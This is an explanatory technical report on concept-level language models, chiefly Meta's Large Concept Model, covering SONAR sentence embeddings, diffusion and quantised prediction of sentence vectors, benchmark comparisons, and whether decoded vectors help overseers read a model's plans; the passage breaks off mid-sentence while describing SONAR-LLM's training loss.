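# Language models that predict sentence embeddings before decoding them into words

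## What is a concept-level language model?

A concept-level language model writes text one sentence at a time. It first predicts a vector, a list of numbers that represents the whole sentence, and a separate component then turns that vector into words. Most language models, including those behind chat assistants, generate a word or part of a word at a time. The best-known concept-level model is the Large Concept Model (LCM) from Meta's research lab FAIR. In *Large Concept Models*, Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024) trained versions with 1.6 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). They presented these models as proof that the approach was feasible, though still well short of the leading models of the time.

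The model produces a vector for each sentence before it produces any of the words, so a person with the right software can decode the vector, read the resulting text and perhaps change the vector. It is harder to say whether a sequence of these vectors amounts to a plan, and the answer depends on how the model's parts work.

### Tokens, embeddings, encoders and decoders

A token is a word or a piece of a word; "unhappiness" might consist of the tokens "un", "happi" and "ness". An ordinary, token-level model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, typically around 100,000. It computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary given the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. During training, developers run the model over large amounts of text and adjust its parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that came next.

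An embedding is a vector that represents a piece of text, with similar meanings placed close together. "The bridge is shut" and "Nobody can cross the bridge" should get nearby vectors, and "My aunt keeps bees" should get one farther away. Researchers often measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A sentence embedding has the same length however long the sentence is, and the embeddings in LCM have 1,024 numbers each. Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, shows part of the embedding for "My name is SONAR.", which begins with −0.0053, 0.0020, −0.0006 and ends with 0.0094, −0.0009, 0.0070, but a person can't read the name from these numbers.

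The encoder turns a sentence into a vector, and the decoder turns the vector back into words. Many embedding models have only an encoder, which is enough for comparing texts in a search engine but not for generating text. LCM has both, and its decoder is a small token-level model that generates one token at a time, using the sentence vector at each step. A concept-level model therefore still generates tokens, but only after it has predicted a vector that represents what the sentence will convey.

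### From three sentences to a fourth

Suppose the text so far is: "The river rose overnight. By morning the town had closed the bridge. The school sent its pupils home." (The example is made up, but the steps are those of LCM.)

First, a program splits the text into sentences. This is easy here but hard on the open web, where punctuation may be missing and a single sentence can run on for a paragraph. Barrault and colleagues compared two splitters on 10,000 documents, about 500,000 sentences. They encoded each piece, decoded it again and measured how much of the original wording they recovered. Recovery was worst for pieces longer than about 250 characters, so they chose a splitter called Segment Any Text and capped each piece at 200 characters. A long legal sentence therefore enters LCM as two or more units. *SONAR-LLM* (2025), a later model that uses the same embeddings, uses a different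 splitter called Punkt.

Next, the encoder turns each of the three sentences into 1,024 numbers. The encoder and decoder come from SONAR, an existing Meta system, and stay fixed while LCM trains. From this point on, LCM has no access to the words "river" or "school". Its input is a sequence of three items, whereas a token-level model would have about twenty.

The LCM itself is a transformer, the type of neural network used in nearly all current language models, in which the computation at each position can use information from earlier positions. It takes the three vectors and produces a fourth, which represents the next sentence. That sentence could be one of many, such as a report that classes resumed on Thursday or that engineers inspected the pillars. A point midway between the vectors for those two sentences may not correspond to any sensible sentence, so the method of prediction matters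 a lot in these models.

The fourth vector then joins the input, and LCM predicts a fifth without needing to decode anything in between. To let the process end, the developers appended the sentence "End of text." to every training document. Generation stops when a new vector has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with either the embedding of that sentence or the vector just before it. The second check stops the model if it has begun to repeat itself.

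Finally, the SONAR decoder turns the new vectors into words in whichever supported language the user chooses. It can decode the same vectors into English, French or Swahili without the LCM running again.

Representing text as sentence embeddings also shortens the sequence. Barrault and colleagues assume 10 to 20 tokens per sentence. A transformer compares positions in pairs, so a document of 100 sentences with 15 tokens each involves 2.25 million token pairs but only 10,000 sentence pairs. The actual reduction in computation is smaller, because the encoder and decoder still have to process every token within its own sentence, and some ways of predicting a vector take many passes.

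### How SONAR fits a sentence into one vector

LCM can express only what SONAR's vectors can represent, so it depends a good deal on how Meta built them. Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023) built SONAR from NLLB 1B, a Meta translation model with about a billion parameters and 24 layers in each of its encoder and decoder. NLLB's encoder produces one vector for every token of the source sentence, and its decoder can use all of them as it writes the translation. SONAR averages these vectors into a single one, which is all its decoder receives.

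The developers then trained this narrowed model on three objectives at once. The main one was translation: encode a sentence in one language, decode it in another. The second was denoising, in which the encoder receives a damaged sentence and the decoder must restore the original. The third acts on the vectors directly. It takes a sentence and its translation and penalises the mean squared error (MSE) between their embeddings, that is, the average squared difference between corresponding numbers. The total loss, the quantity that training drives down, was

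$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{denoising}}$$

The trial results below, averaged over 200 languages, explain why the weight on denoising is small. BLEU measures overlap in wording with a reference text, so higher is better. The last column gives the error rate when a program tries to pick out a sentence's translation from among decoys with, for example, a changed number or name.

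| Training objective | Translation into English (BLEU) | Reproducing the input (BLEU) | Search errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 33.2 | 28.6 | 19.6 |
| Translation and plain copying | 17.6 | 94.6 | 65.7 |
| Translation and MSE | 31.7 | 27.2 | 14.3 |
| All three, as in SONAR | 32.9 | 32.4 | 15.2 |
| SONAR with extra decoder training | 32.7 | 41.7 | 15.2 |

The row on plain copying shows that when the developers trained the model to reproduce its input exactly, it did so almost perfectly, so 1,024 numbers can encode nearly all the wording of a typical sentence. But the vectors then stopped lining up across languages, and translation into English collapsed. Duquenne and colleagues instead kept a space in which sentences with the same meaning lie close together, and accepted that the decoder would often paraphrase. LCM uses this same space.

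One vector can be decoded into many languages. In the documentation for the SONAR software, PyPI's *sonar space*, the encoding call takes the sentences and their source language but no target language. The encoder therefore cannot tailor its vector to French or Swahili output and has to include whatever a decoder would need for any of them. Translation training also encourages sentences with the same meaning to have similar vectors. If a German and a Hindi sentence must both be decoded into the same English sentence, the decoder's job is easiest when their vectors are nearly identical. Duquenne and colleagues point out that this isn't guaranteed, since a deep decoder could learn to map two distant vectors to the same words. The MSE term addresses this by penalizing the distance between the vectors of translated sentences. It would not work alone, because a model can bring the error to zero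 by giving every sentence the same vector. Translation and denoising prevent this because the decoder cannot tell sentences apart unless their vectors differ.

Duquenne and colleagues used SONAR to encode a long news sentence about Dr. Ehud Ur, a professor of medicine in Halifax, Nova Scotia, and decode it back into English. The decoded sentence kept the names, the university and the clinical division, but "chair" became "chairman", "cautioned" became "warned", and research in its "early days" was now in its "early stages". SONAR reconstructs some other sentences less accurately.

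SONAR is also an imperfect fit for LCM because of how it was trained. It learned from translation data made up mostly of short sentences, and its training brings sentences with nearly the same meaning together. Barrault and colleagues concede that this guarantees nothing about sentences that are only loosely related, as consecutive sentences usually are.

Meta has since rebuilt the SONAR embedding space. *Omnilingual SONAR* (Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) extended it to 4,200 language varieties and added code and mathematical expressions. It also introduced a contrastive loss that pulls translations together and pushes apart similar sentences that aren't translations, and it reports half as many search errors as the best earlier models on a 200-language test. *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment* (Qiu, Duquenne and Schwenk, 2026) mapped images and video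 into the SONAR space. The 2024 LCM predates these changes and uses the 2023 embeddings.

### Why a sentence counts as a "concept"

Barrault and colleagues illustrate the motivation for concept-level models with a researcher preparing a fifteen-minute talk. She outlines a flow of ideas rather than writing out every word. If she gives the talk again, she may use different words or even a different language, but the flow stays the same. Barrault and colleagues argue that token-level models lack explicit planning at more than one level of abstraction. They acknowledge that such models may learn some hierarchy implicitly, but they expect a model with an explicit hierarchy to write more coherent long texts.

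The analogy with a speaker's outline is loose because an outline is much coarser than LCM's sequence of vectors. An outline for a fifteen-minute talk might have ten points, each of which the speaker expands into many sentences, whereas LCM produces one vector for every sentence of the finished text, in order. The sequence leaves the wording and the language open but has as much content as the text. Producing a speaker's outline would require a layer coarser than the sentence, as the LCM paper acknowledges. The paper describes its two levels, tokens and sentences, as a first step, and reports a small extension in which the model predicts an additional vector at paragraph breaks to describe what comes next.

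"Large Concept Models" defines a concept as "an abstract atomic idea" and in practice treats each sentence as one concept. The reason is language independence, since a sentence usually has a translation but single words seldom match one to one across languages. The paper acknowledges drawbacks to this choice. A sentence of more than 120 characters may well contain several ideas. Most sentences in even a very large corpus also occur only once, so the model rarely trains on the same unit twice, while a token-level model trains on common tokens millions of times.

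In this literature, a "concept" is one sentence as represented by its embedding. No single coordinate or direction in that embedding has to correspond to a nameable idea. Other researchers use the word differently. In *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, for instance, concepts are features that a second network extracts from a model's internal activity, and the model mixes its predictions of these features into ordinary token-by-token processing.

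### Earlier models that worked in sentences

The idea of predicting a sentence's embedding is older than LCM. In *Toward Better Storylines with Sentence-Level Language Models* (2020), Ippolito, Eck and colleagues built a small network that reads the embeddings of a story's sentences so far and predicts an embedding for the next. Their system had no decoder and instead chose the best match from the embeddings of a fixed set of existing sentences. Those sentences were already fluent, so the network could use its capacity for coherence. On one test set, it chose the correct one of two endings for a four-sentence story 73.0% of the time, compared with 59.9% for GPT-2, a token-level model from OpenAI, even after GPT-2 was further trained on such stories. When the system ranked about 98,000 candidates, the true ending was in the top ten about 10% of the time. Common first names lie close together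 in the embedding space, which led to at least one error. For a story about a girl named Becky who wraps herself up on a cold night, the top choice was an ending about someone called Laura.

Models could generate new sentences once they had a decoder to turn predicted vectors into words. In *INSET*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained an encoder and decoder to compress and restore single sentences, then trained a transformer, which they called a semantic planner, to predict the vector of a missing sentence. They used seven-sentence passages from hotel reviews and recipes, with the fourth sentence removed. They too found a trade-off between copying and meaning. When the encoder and decoder were trained for too long, they tended to memorise individual tokens, and nearby vectors no longer decoded into similar sentences, so the researchers stopped training early.

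In *SentenceVAE*, An, Chen and colleagues (2024) mainly wanted to make generation faster, but they started from much the same idea as Meta's team, that a speaker forms the content of a sentence before uttering it word by word. They added a sentence encoder and decoder to existing token-level models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and reported that generation became 204% to 365% faster. Their splitter cuts at commas as well as full stops, so many of the units it treats as sentences are clauses. Barrault and colleagues point out that, unlike in LCM, the model's output vectors are not in the same space as its input vectors. SentenceVAE must therefore decode each predicted sentence into text and encode that text again before it can predict the next one. LCM can predict the embeddings for a whole document without decoding any of them, and Barrault and colleagues believe it is the first fully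 generative model to work entirely in a sentence space from which text can be recovered.

### Concept trajectories and plans

A concept trajectory is the ordered sequence of sentence embeddings that a model produces for a text. In the flood example, it runs from the fourth vector to the one that resembles "End of text." Calling this sequence a plan requires care, because researchers who look for planning in token-level models now require more than a forecast as evidence of it.

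*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a rhyme to illustrate the difference between planning and improvising. A model receives the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and must write the second line of the couplet. It could improvise, writing one token after another and choosing a rhyme only at the end, or it could plan, selecting "rabbit" early and building the line toward it. Both processes could produce the same couplet, but when the model plans, an internal representation of "rabbit" is active before the word is written and influences the tokens leading up to it.

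A plan has to influence the text causally. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. An observer with access to the model's internals could probably predict many of its future tokens, even though the task requires no planning. This report therefore uses "plan" to mean a representation of upcoming content that exists before the text is written, where changing the representation changes the text.

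By this definition, a single LCM vector is almost trivially a plan for its own sentence. It exists before the words do, and the decoder has no other source of content, so a large enough change to the vector must change the sentence. It is an open question whether the early vectors in a trajectory already determine what later sentences will convey, or whether LCM also generates text without planning ahead, but one sentence at a time instead of one word.

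A concept-level model seems easier to supervise than a token-level model. In a token-level model, plans may be "entirely invisible to behavioral evaluation" (*Where's the Plan?*, 2026), so researchers have to probe the network's internal activity to find them. To show that a representation matters, they transplant activity from one run into another and check whether the output changes. A concept-level model's intermediate results are sentence vectors, which an existing decoder can turn into text. An overseer could inspect where a text is heading, replace one vector and let the model continue from there. Barrault and colleagues list easier reading and local editing by users among the advantages of their approach.

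Decoding the vector for the next sentence lets an overseer read that sentence slightly early, and decoding a whole trajectory of vectors lets them read a draft. They gain more than this only if the vectors contain information about where the text is heading that the finished sentences don't show, or if changing a vector steers the rest of the text more reliably than rewriting a sentence would.

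## How does the model choose the next sentence vector?

How the model arrives at a predicted vector partly determines what an overseer can learn from it. The flood story could continue with classes resuming or with engineers inspecting the pillars, but LCM has to output a single vector.

A token-level model handles this kind of uncertainty by assigning a probability to every possible next token, but it is impossible to list a probability for every possible next sentence. Barrault and colleagues call the number of possible sentences virtually unlimited and note that, even given a long context, the next sentence is more uncertain than the next token.

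Barrault and colleagues tried three ways of producing the next sentence vector with models of the same size: predicting it directly, generating it by diffusion, and breaking it into a series of choices from finite lists.

### Why direct prediction produces an average

The simplest version, Base-LCM, is an ordinary transformer with an adapter at each end. The input adapter rescales each of the SONAR vector's 1,024 coordinates by subtracting its median and dividing by the spread of the middle half of its values. It then maps the rescaled vector to the 2,048 numbers that the transformer works with, and the output adapter maps the transformer's output back to a SONAR vector. The developers train the model to reduce the squared error, summed over the coordinates, between the predicted vector and the vector of the actual next sentence.

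Minimizing squared error goes wrong when the same context can lead to different sentences. Suppose the space has two dimensions, and half of all documents continue with a sentence at (1, 0) and the other half with one at (0, 1). If the model predicts (1, 0), its squared error is 0 half the time and 1² + 1² = 2 the other half, or 1 on average. If it predicts the midpoint (0.5, 0.5), the error is always 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The midpoint therefore has half the average error, even though no document continues with a sentence there.

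The same holds for any number of continuations in any number of dimensions. Let $m$ be the average of the possible next vectors, weighted by how likely each one is. The expected squared error of a prediction $c$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-c\rVert^2 = \lVert c-m\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-m\rVert^2$$

where $x$ is the vector of the true next sentence. The last term measures how widely the continuations scatter around their average, and the model has no influence over it. Training can therefore lower the error only by moving $c$ toward $m$. More data or more parameters would bring Base-LCM closer to the average, which is the wrong target.

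A model that picked a real continuation with the right probabilities would have an expected squared error exactly twice the minimum (1 instead of 0.5 in the example), because its choice and the true sentence would vary independently around $m$. So a large distance between the predicted sentence and the true one doesn't show that a model is bad.

Averaging does little harm where the context leaves only one plausible continuation, or several that mean nearly the same thing, because SONAR places paraphrases close together. It does the most harm where the text could continue in quite different ways, which is also where an overseer would most want to know what comes next.

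### Diffusion

Image generators face a similar problem. Many different pictures fit the caption "a dog on a beach", and their pixel-by-pixel average would be a blur. Systems such as DALL-E 3 and Imagen Video deal with this by using diffusion, which Barrault and colleagues applied to sentence vectors. *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) set out the basic idea of slowly destroying the structure in data by adding noise and training a model to restore it. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) used this method to generate high-quality images.

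LCM's training program adds the noise according to the formula

$$x_t = \alpha_t\,x_0 + \sigma_t\,\varepsilon, \qquad \alpha_t^2+\sigma_t^2=1$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean vector of a real sentence, and $\varepsilon$ is a vector of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The noise level $t$ runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (only noise), and LCM divides this range into 100 steps.

In a training step on the flood story, for example, the program takes the vector of the real fourth sentence, picks a random noise level and adds that much noise. LCM receives the noisy vector, the noise level and the clean vectors of the first three sentences, and estimates the clean fourth vector. The loss is the squared error of that estimate.

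It may seem odd to use squared error again, since it caused the averaging in Base-LCM. But Base-LCM has only the context to go on, whereas the diffusion model also has a noisy copy of the answer. As the noise falls, this copy rules out more and more of the alternatives. In the two-point example, the best estimate is still a weighted average of (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the weight on (1, 0) is now

$$w = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\alpha_t\,d/\sigma_t^2\right)}$$

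where $d$ is the amount by which the noisy vector's first coordinate exceeds its second. Take $d = 0.4$. When noise dominates ($\sigma_t^2 = 0.9$), $w$ is 0.54 and the estimate lies near the midpoint. When little noise remains ($\sigma_t^2 = 0.1$), the same $d$ gives a weight of 0.98, and the estimate lies almost exactly on (1, 0).

To generate a new sentence, the program starts with a vector of pure noise, and LCM estimates a clean vector from it. This first estimate is close to the average that Base-LCM would produce. The program uses it to compute a slightly less noisy vector, adds a little fresh noise, and runs LCM again at the lower noise level. Small random differences grow as these steps repeat. If the vector happens to be slightly closer to the sentence about engineers, the next estimate shifts toward that sentence and moves the vector closer still. After 40 steps, the vector should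 be at or near one particular sentence. LCM trains on 100 noise levels, but the program skips more than half of them during generation to save computation.

The program adds the finished vector to the context, then starts again from new noise for the next sentence. At 40 steps per sentence, a text of 20 sentences takes 800 steps.

Different starting noise can lead to a different sentence, so the vector that an overseer decodes is one of many the model could have produced. It does not show which other sentences were possible or how likely each was. The overseer could find out only by running the process repeatedly from different noise and comparing the results.

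### Strengthening the influence of the context

A sentence generated this way may still fit the context only loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, devised a remedy for image models, and LCM uses it too. During training, the developers withhold the context at random, in 15% of cases for LCM. The same network thus also learns to estimate a clean vector without any context. During generation, the program obtains both estimates at every step and exaggerates the difference between them. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) gives the formula for models that, like LCM, estimate the clean vector:

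$$\tilde{x} = \hat{x}_{\text{without}} + s\,\left(\hat{x}_{\text{with}} - \hat{x}_{\text{without}}\right)$$

When the guidance scale $s$ is 0, the context has no effect, and when it is 1, the formula gives the ordinary estimate. Values above 1 move the estimate past the ordinary one. For example, if a coordinate is 0.2 without the context and 0.5 with it, a scale of 3, Barrault and colleagues' default, moves it to 1.1. This increases the context's influence but doesn't change the parts of the estimate that would be the same for any text.

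Overshooting can push values out of their normal range. *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* (2023) explains that a large guidance scale makes image models produce overexposed pictures because it inflates the spread of the output values. The paper proposes shrinking the output until its standard deviation matches that of the ordinary context-based estimate. A second setting controls the strength of this correction, and LCM sets it to 0.7.

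Ho and Salimans compare guidance to lowering the temperature in other generative models, which makes individual samples better but more alike. In their example with three overlapping groups of points, stronger guidance moves the groups apart and contracts each into a smaller region. For LCM, the equivalent would be sentences that clearly belong to the flood story but cover fewer of the events that could happen in it.

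### One tower or two

Barrault and colleagues built two diffusion models. One-Tower is a single transformer with 32 layers that processes the context and the noisy vector together. To train it on every sentence of a document at once, the developers put a noisy version of each sentence's vector just before the clean one. Each noisy vector gets its own noise level. When the model denoises a vector, the only clean vectors it can use are those of earlier sentences, since otherwise it could copy the answer.

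Two-Tower uses two transformers. A five-layer "contextualizer" processes the vectors of the preceding sentences, and a 13-layer "denoiser" estimates the clean vector from the noisy one, using the contextualizer's output in every layer. The context stays the same through all 40 steps for a sentence, so the contextualizer processes it only once. The noise level slightly adjusts the scale and offset of the denoiser's internal values. Barrault and colleagues chose Two-Tower for their 7-billion-parameter model because it needs less memory for long texts.

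Both designs generate one sentence at a time. The Two-Tower denoiser has no access to the noisy vectors at other positions, and Barrault and colleagues mention denoising several vectors at once only as a possible extension. With that extension, a model could adjust the fourth sentence to suit the sixth while both were unfinished. In LCM as published, the fourth vector is final before work on the fifth begins, so the fourth sentence can prepare for the sixth only if the model has learned from its training documents which sentences tend to set up later ones.

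### Breaking the vector into choices from lists

Diffusion treats sentence vectors as points in a continuous space. But text is discrete, and Barrault and colleagues note that all sentences below a given length form a cloud of separate points in SONAR space. This led them to try quantisation, which goes back to choosing from finite lists.

Quantisation replaces a vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list of vectors, called a codebook. One codebook of 8,192 entries would be much too coarse to represent every sentence, so the quantised model, Quant-LCM, uses 64 of them in sequence. The program finds the entry in the first codebook nearest to the sentence vector and subtracts it from that vector. It then repeats the process on the remainder with each of the other codebooks in turn. The sum of the chosen entries approximates the original vector, and the first few alone give a rough version.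 The developers fitted the codebooks to 15 million English sentences from the web.

Each of the 64 choices has 8,192 (2¹³) options, so together they can represent 2⁸³², or about 10²⁵⁰, different vectors. The approximation still loses a good deal of information. When Barrault and colleagues decoded quantised vectors, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with the original wording, was about 70% of the score for unquantised vectors. They raised it by training the decoder further on quantised vectors.

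To generate a sentence, Quant-LCM starts from a vector of zeros and adds one codebook entry at a time. Barrault and colleagues tested two ways of picking the entry:

- Quant-LCM-d outputs a probability for each of the 8,192 entries, much as a token-level model does for its tokens. Multiplying the probabilities of the 64 chosen entries gives a probability for the whole vector, which diffusion doesn't directly provide.
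- Quant-LCM-c estimates the complete vector by squared error. The program then takes the codebook entry closest to the part still missing, or draws one at random with closer entries more likely.

The first estimate in Quant-LCM-c is an average, like Base-LCM's. After the program adds an actual entry, the next estimate takes that entry into account, so later steps refine one possibility instead of blending them all.

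A more recent system uses codebooks for a similar reason. According to the *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), a model that predicted continuous vectors directly could output arbitrary points in the space. The system works with groups of tokens instead of sentences. It blends codebook entries in proportion to their predicted probabilities, which keeps each prediction within the range the entries span. But its developers train it with squared error, so its predictions can still fall between two alternatives.

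### Deciding when to stop

A token-level model ends a text by choosing a special end token from its vocabulary. LCM instead uses the similarity rule described earlier, which compares each new vector with the embedding of "End of text." and with the previous vector.

The stopping rule works only if the model clearly chooses between ending and continuing, which averaging can prevent. Suppose a text could either end or continue with one particular sentence, and the embeddings of "End of text." and that sentence have the same length and are at right angles. If both outcomes are equally likely, a model trained on squared error outputs the midpoint. Its cosine similarity with "End of text." is only 0.71, so generation continues. The average passes the 0.9 threshold only when the probability of ending is above about 67%. A diffusion model should instead output a vector near one of the two embeddings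 and stop about as often as real texts do.

Other developers have kept the rule or made it stricter. The example code in mimir-lcm's *Model Card for Mimir-1.6B*, which documents a Two-Tower model built outside Meta, sets both thresholds to 0.9. *SONAR-LLM* uses the sentence "End of sequence." with a threshold of 0.98 and generates at most 32 sentences.

### The comparison at 1.6 billion parameters

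To find out which approach works best, Barrault and colleagues trained all five models, each with about 1.6 billion parameters, on Fineweb-edu, a collection of educational web pages. Each model trained for 250,000 steps on batches of 229,000 sentences, or about 57 billion sentence vectors. The researchers then tested the models on short stories, web pages, Wikipedia articles and books. The web pages were 1,000 documents from the C4 dataset, with a median length of 11 sentences. At each point in a document, the model received the real preceding sentences and predicted the next one.

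Researchers usually score token-level models by the probability they assign to the real text, but LCM provides no such probability, so Barrault and colleagues used five other measures. The simplest is the distance between the predicted vector and the vector of the true next sentence. For the round-trip distance, they decoded the prediction into words, encoded those words again and measured the distance from the new vector to the true one. Contrastive accuracy is the percentage of other sentences in the batch that are farther from the prediction than the true sentence is.

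The paraphrasing score measures how much a model repeats itself. It is the highest similarity between the prediction and any earlier sentence, divided by the same figure for the true next sentence. A score above 1 means the prediction is closer to the earlier text than the true next sentence is.

Mutual information measures how well the decoded sentence fits the context. The researchers had GPT-2, a small token-level model, compute the probability of the sentence $s$ twice, once alone and once after the ten preceding sentences:

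$$\text{MI} = \frac{1}{|s|}\left(\log p(s \mid \text{context}) - \log p(s)\right)$$

where $|s|$ is the number of tokens in the sentence. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, but its description and results fit the order shown here.) A positive value means that the context makes the sentence more likely, and a value near zero means that the sentence could just as well have come from another document.

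The C4 results were as follows.

| Model | Distance to true sentence | Round-trip distance | Contrastive accuracy | Paraphrasing | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-LCM | 0.204 | 0.261 | 69.1% | 1.964 | −0.105 |
| One-Tower | 0.279 | 0.273 | 77.1% | 2.239 | 1.110 |
| Two-Tower | 0.265 | 0.261 | 75.4% | 2.265 | 1.134 |
| Quant-LCM-c | 0.279 | 0.283 | 77.2% | 2.013 | 0.715 |
| Quant-LCM-d | 0.270 | 0.282 | 75.0% | 1.808 | 0.359 |

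Base-LCM's predictions are closest to the true sentence, as expected, because its training minimises that distance. Two-Tower's distance is 1.3 times as large. A model that sampled perfectly from the possible next sentences would have twice the squared error of one that perfectly predicted their average, making its distance about 1.4 times as large, so a gap of this size is not evidence that Two-Tower is worse.

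The models rank in the opposite order on mutual information. With natural logarithms, Two-Tower's score of 1.134 means that the context makes each token of its sentences about three times as likely under GPT-2, on average. Base-LCM's sentences lie near the true ones in the embedding space, but the context makes each of their tokens about 10% less likely, so GPT-2's probabilities give no evidence that the sentences belong to the document.

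Barrault and colleagues conclude that Base-LCM outputs the average of many plausible continuations, which may not correspond to any relevant point in SONAR space. The round-trip distances suggest the same. When the researchers decoded Base-LCM's vectors and encoded the resulting text, the distance to the true sentence rose from 0.204 to 0.261. The predicted vectors must therefore have been at least 0.057 away, on average, from the re-encoded vectors, which represent real text. On stories, Wikipedia and books, the distance rose by 0.054 to 0.060. Base-LCM's advantage in distance disappears once its vectors are decoded into text.

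Two-Tower's distance on C4 hardly changed, from 0.265 to 0.261. This fits the view that its vectors already lie near real sentences, but it is weaker evidence, because a vector can move a long way when it is decoded and re-encoded and still end up just as far from the true sentence. Measuring the distance between each prediction and its re-encoded version would settle the question.

Mutual information has a weakness too, because a model can raise it by repeating the context. If LCM wrote "The town had closed the bridge" a second time, GPT-2 would give the sentence a high probability. All five models stay much closer to earlier sentences than the real authors did, and Barrault and colleagues acknowledge that the diffusion models paraphrase the most, consistent with their higher mutual information. Some of Two-Tower's lead over the quantised models may therefore come from repetition. But repetition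 can't explain Base-LCM's low score, because Quant-LCM-d paraphrases less than Base-LCM on C4 and still scores 0.359.

The ranking held up when the models wrote whole stories. Barrault and colleagues trained them further on synthetic stories, then scored the coherence of their output with a model that distinguishes natural documents from ones with shuffled sentences. On a scale from 0 to 1, Base-LCM scored 0.482, the quantised models 0.704 and 0.847, Two-Tower 0.938 and One-Tower 0.968. Neither diffusion model (One-Tower or Two-Tower) was consistently better across the tests.

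*SONAR-LLM*, a paper from a group outside Meta, found the same order. The researchers used Meta's code to train squared-error and diffusion LCMs on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and asked GPT-4o to rate the stories that the models wrote. In the largest versions, the diffusion model scored 2.9 for coherence and 3.9 for grammar, compared with 1.3 and 2.1 for the squared-error model. The same SONAR decoder wrote the sentences for both models, so the difference in grammar must come from the vectors it received. The diffusion model's scores were still low, so diffusion solved only part of the problem in this test.

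### What guidance and noise schedules trade off

The results for Two-Tower depend on settings that the user chooses. Barrault and colleagues generated text for C4 documents at different guidance scales and found that mutual information, paraphrasing and the distance to the true sentence all rose with the scale. Strong guidance therefore keeps the text on its subject but makes it more repetitive. This was clearer in the quantised models, which repeated whole sentences in longer texts when guidance was high or temperature was low. The researchers therefore reduced the guidance scale to 1 for Quant-LCM-d and 1.5 for Quant-LCM-c. The example code in mimir-lcm's model card also uses 1.5, half of Meta's default.

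In principle, generation should begin with noise at full strength, a standard deviation of 1, but Two-Tower's mutual information was highest when the starting noise was between 0.5 and 0.7. This is a little surprising, because Ho and Salimans report that reducing the noise during generation makes images blurry. LCM reduces only the starting noise, which may explain the difference. More starting noise usually gave longer sentences. Running more than 40 steps also raised mutual information, but with diminishing gains and little improvement in the text.

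The noise schedule, which developers choose before training, determines how much of the training time goes to lightly, moderately and heavily noised vectors. Barrault and colleagues trained Two-Tower with seven schedules, including these four, again scored on C4.

| Schedule | Distance to true sentence | Round-trip distance | Contrastive accuracy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine (default) | 0.265 | 0.261 | 75.4% | 1.134 |
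| Quadratic, with more weight on heavy noise | 0.270 | 0.265 | 76.2% | 1.252 |
| Sigmoid, narrow range of noise | 0.252 | 0.255 | 70.6% | 0.936 |
| Sigmoid, wide range of noise | 0.307 | 0.265 | 80.3% | 1.154 |

With the narrow schedule, most training takes place at similar, fairly heavy noise levels. The model then behaves somewhat like Base-LCM: its predictions are closer to the true sentence, but its contrastive accuracy and mutual information are lower. The wide schedule has the opposite effect, producing predictions that are the farthest from the true sentence but the best at singling it out from the other sentences in the batch. Barrault and colleagues describe this model as learning "to contrast more than to regress".

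The wide schedule also makes the round-trip distances harder to interpret. When the researchers decode and re-encode its predictions, their average distance from the true sentence falls from 0.307 to 0.265. The vectors must therefore move by at least 0.042 on average, nearly as much as the minimum for Base-LCM, so they too seem to lie some way from real sentences. But the round trip brings them closer to the true sentence, whereas it takes Base-LCM's vectors farther away. A difference between the distances before and after the round trip shows that predictions lie away from real text, and whether the distance rises or falls helps to show if averaging is the cause.

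The researchers also tried giving some training examples more weight than others. Adjusting the weights by noise level didn't help. When they gave less weight to sentences whose meaning is easily lost under noise, contrastive accuracy on C4 rose from 75.4% to 76.5%, but mutual information fell slightly, from 1.134 to 1.103.

Diffusion doesn't give a probability for each possible continuation, as token-level models do by design, and no choice of schedule or guidance scale changes that. With such probabilities, LCM could generate several candidate sentences at each point, continue each of them and keep the sequence with the best total score. Barrault and colleagues say their diffusion models can't yet do this. They also suspect that diffusion performs worse because its training loss doesn't directly compare the right answer with wrong ones, as token-level training does. They argue that such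 a comparison matters most where accuracy is critical, as in multiple-choice questions, code and mathematics. Quant-LCM-d does train this way but performed poorly, and they suggest this is because Meta had not designed SONAR's vectors for quantisation. When Janeiro and colleagues later adapted the two-tower design to Meta's newer embeddings, they dropped diffusion and trained the model on the words of the next sentence.

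## What other ways of predicting sentences or larger units have been tried?

Before Janeiro and colleagues, *SONAR-LLM* trained a concept-level model on words instead of vectors. This work, from a group outside Meta, combined LCM's sentence vectors with the training signal of an ordinary language model. Later designs moved further away from LCM. One still used sentences as units but did not predict their vectors in advance. Others applied the prediction step to groups of four tokens or to codes for a whole text. These choices determine whether a person can still read the intermediate vectors.

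### Training a sentence vector on words

SONAR-LLM uses the same encoder, decoder and 1,024-number vectors as LCM. Its transformer, like Base-LCM's, takes the vectors of the sentences so far and outputs one vector for the next sentence in a single pass. The two models differ in how the training program calculates the error.

Suppose the flood story continues with "Classes resumed on Thursday." For Base-LCM, the program would encode this sentence and measure the distance between its vector and the predicted one. For SONAR-LLM, the program gives the predicted vector to the SONAR decoder, which computes a probability for every possible first token, and notes the probability of "Classes". It then gives the decoder this correct token, whatever the decoder would have written itself, and notes the probability of "resumed". It continues like this to the end of the sentence, a procedure that researchers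 call teacher forcing. The loss is

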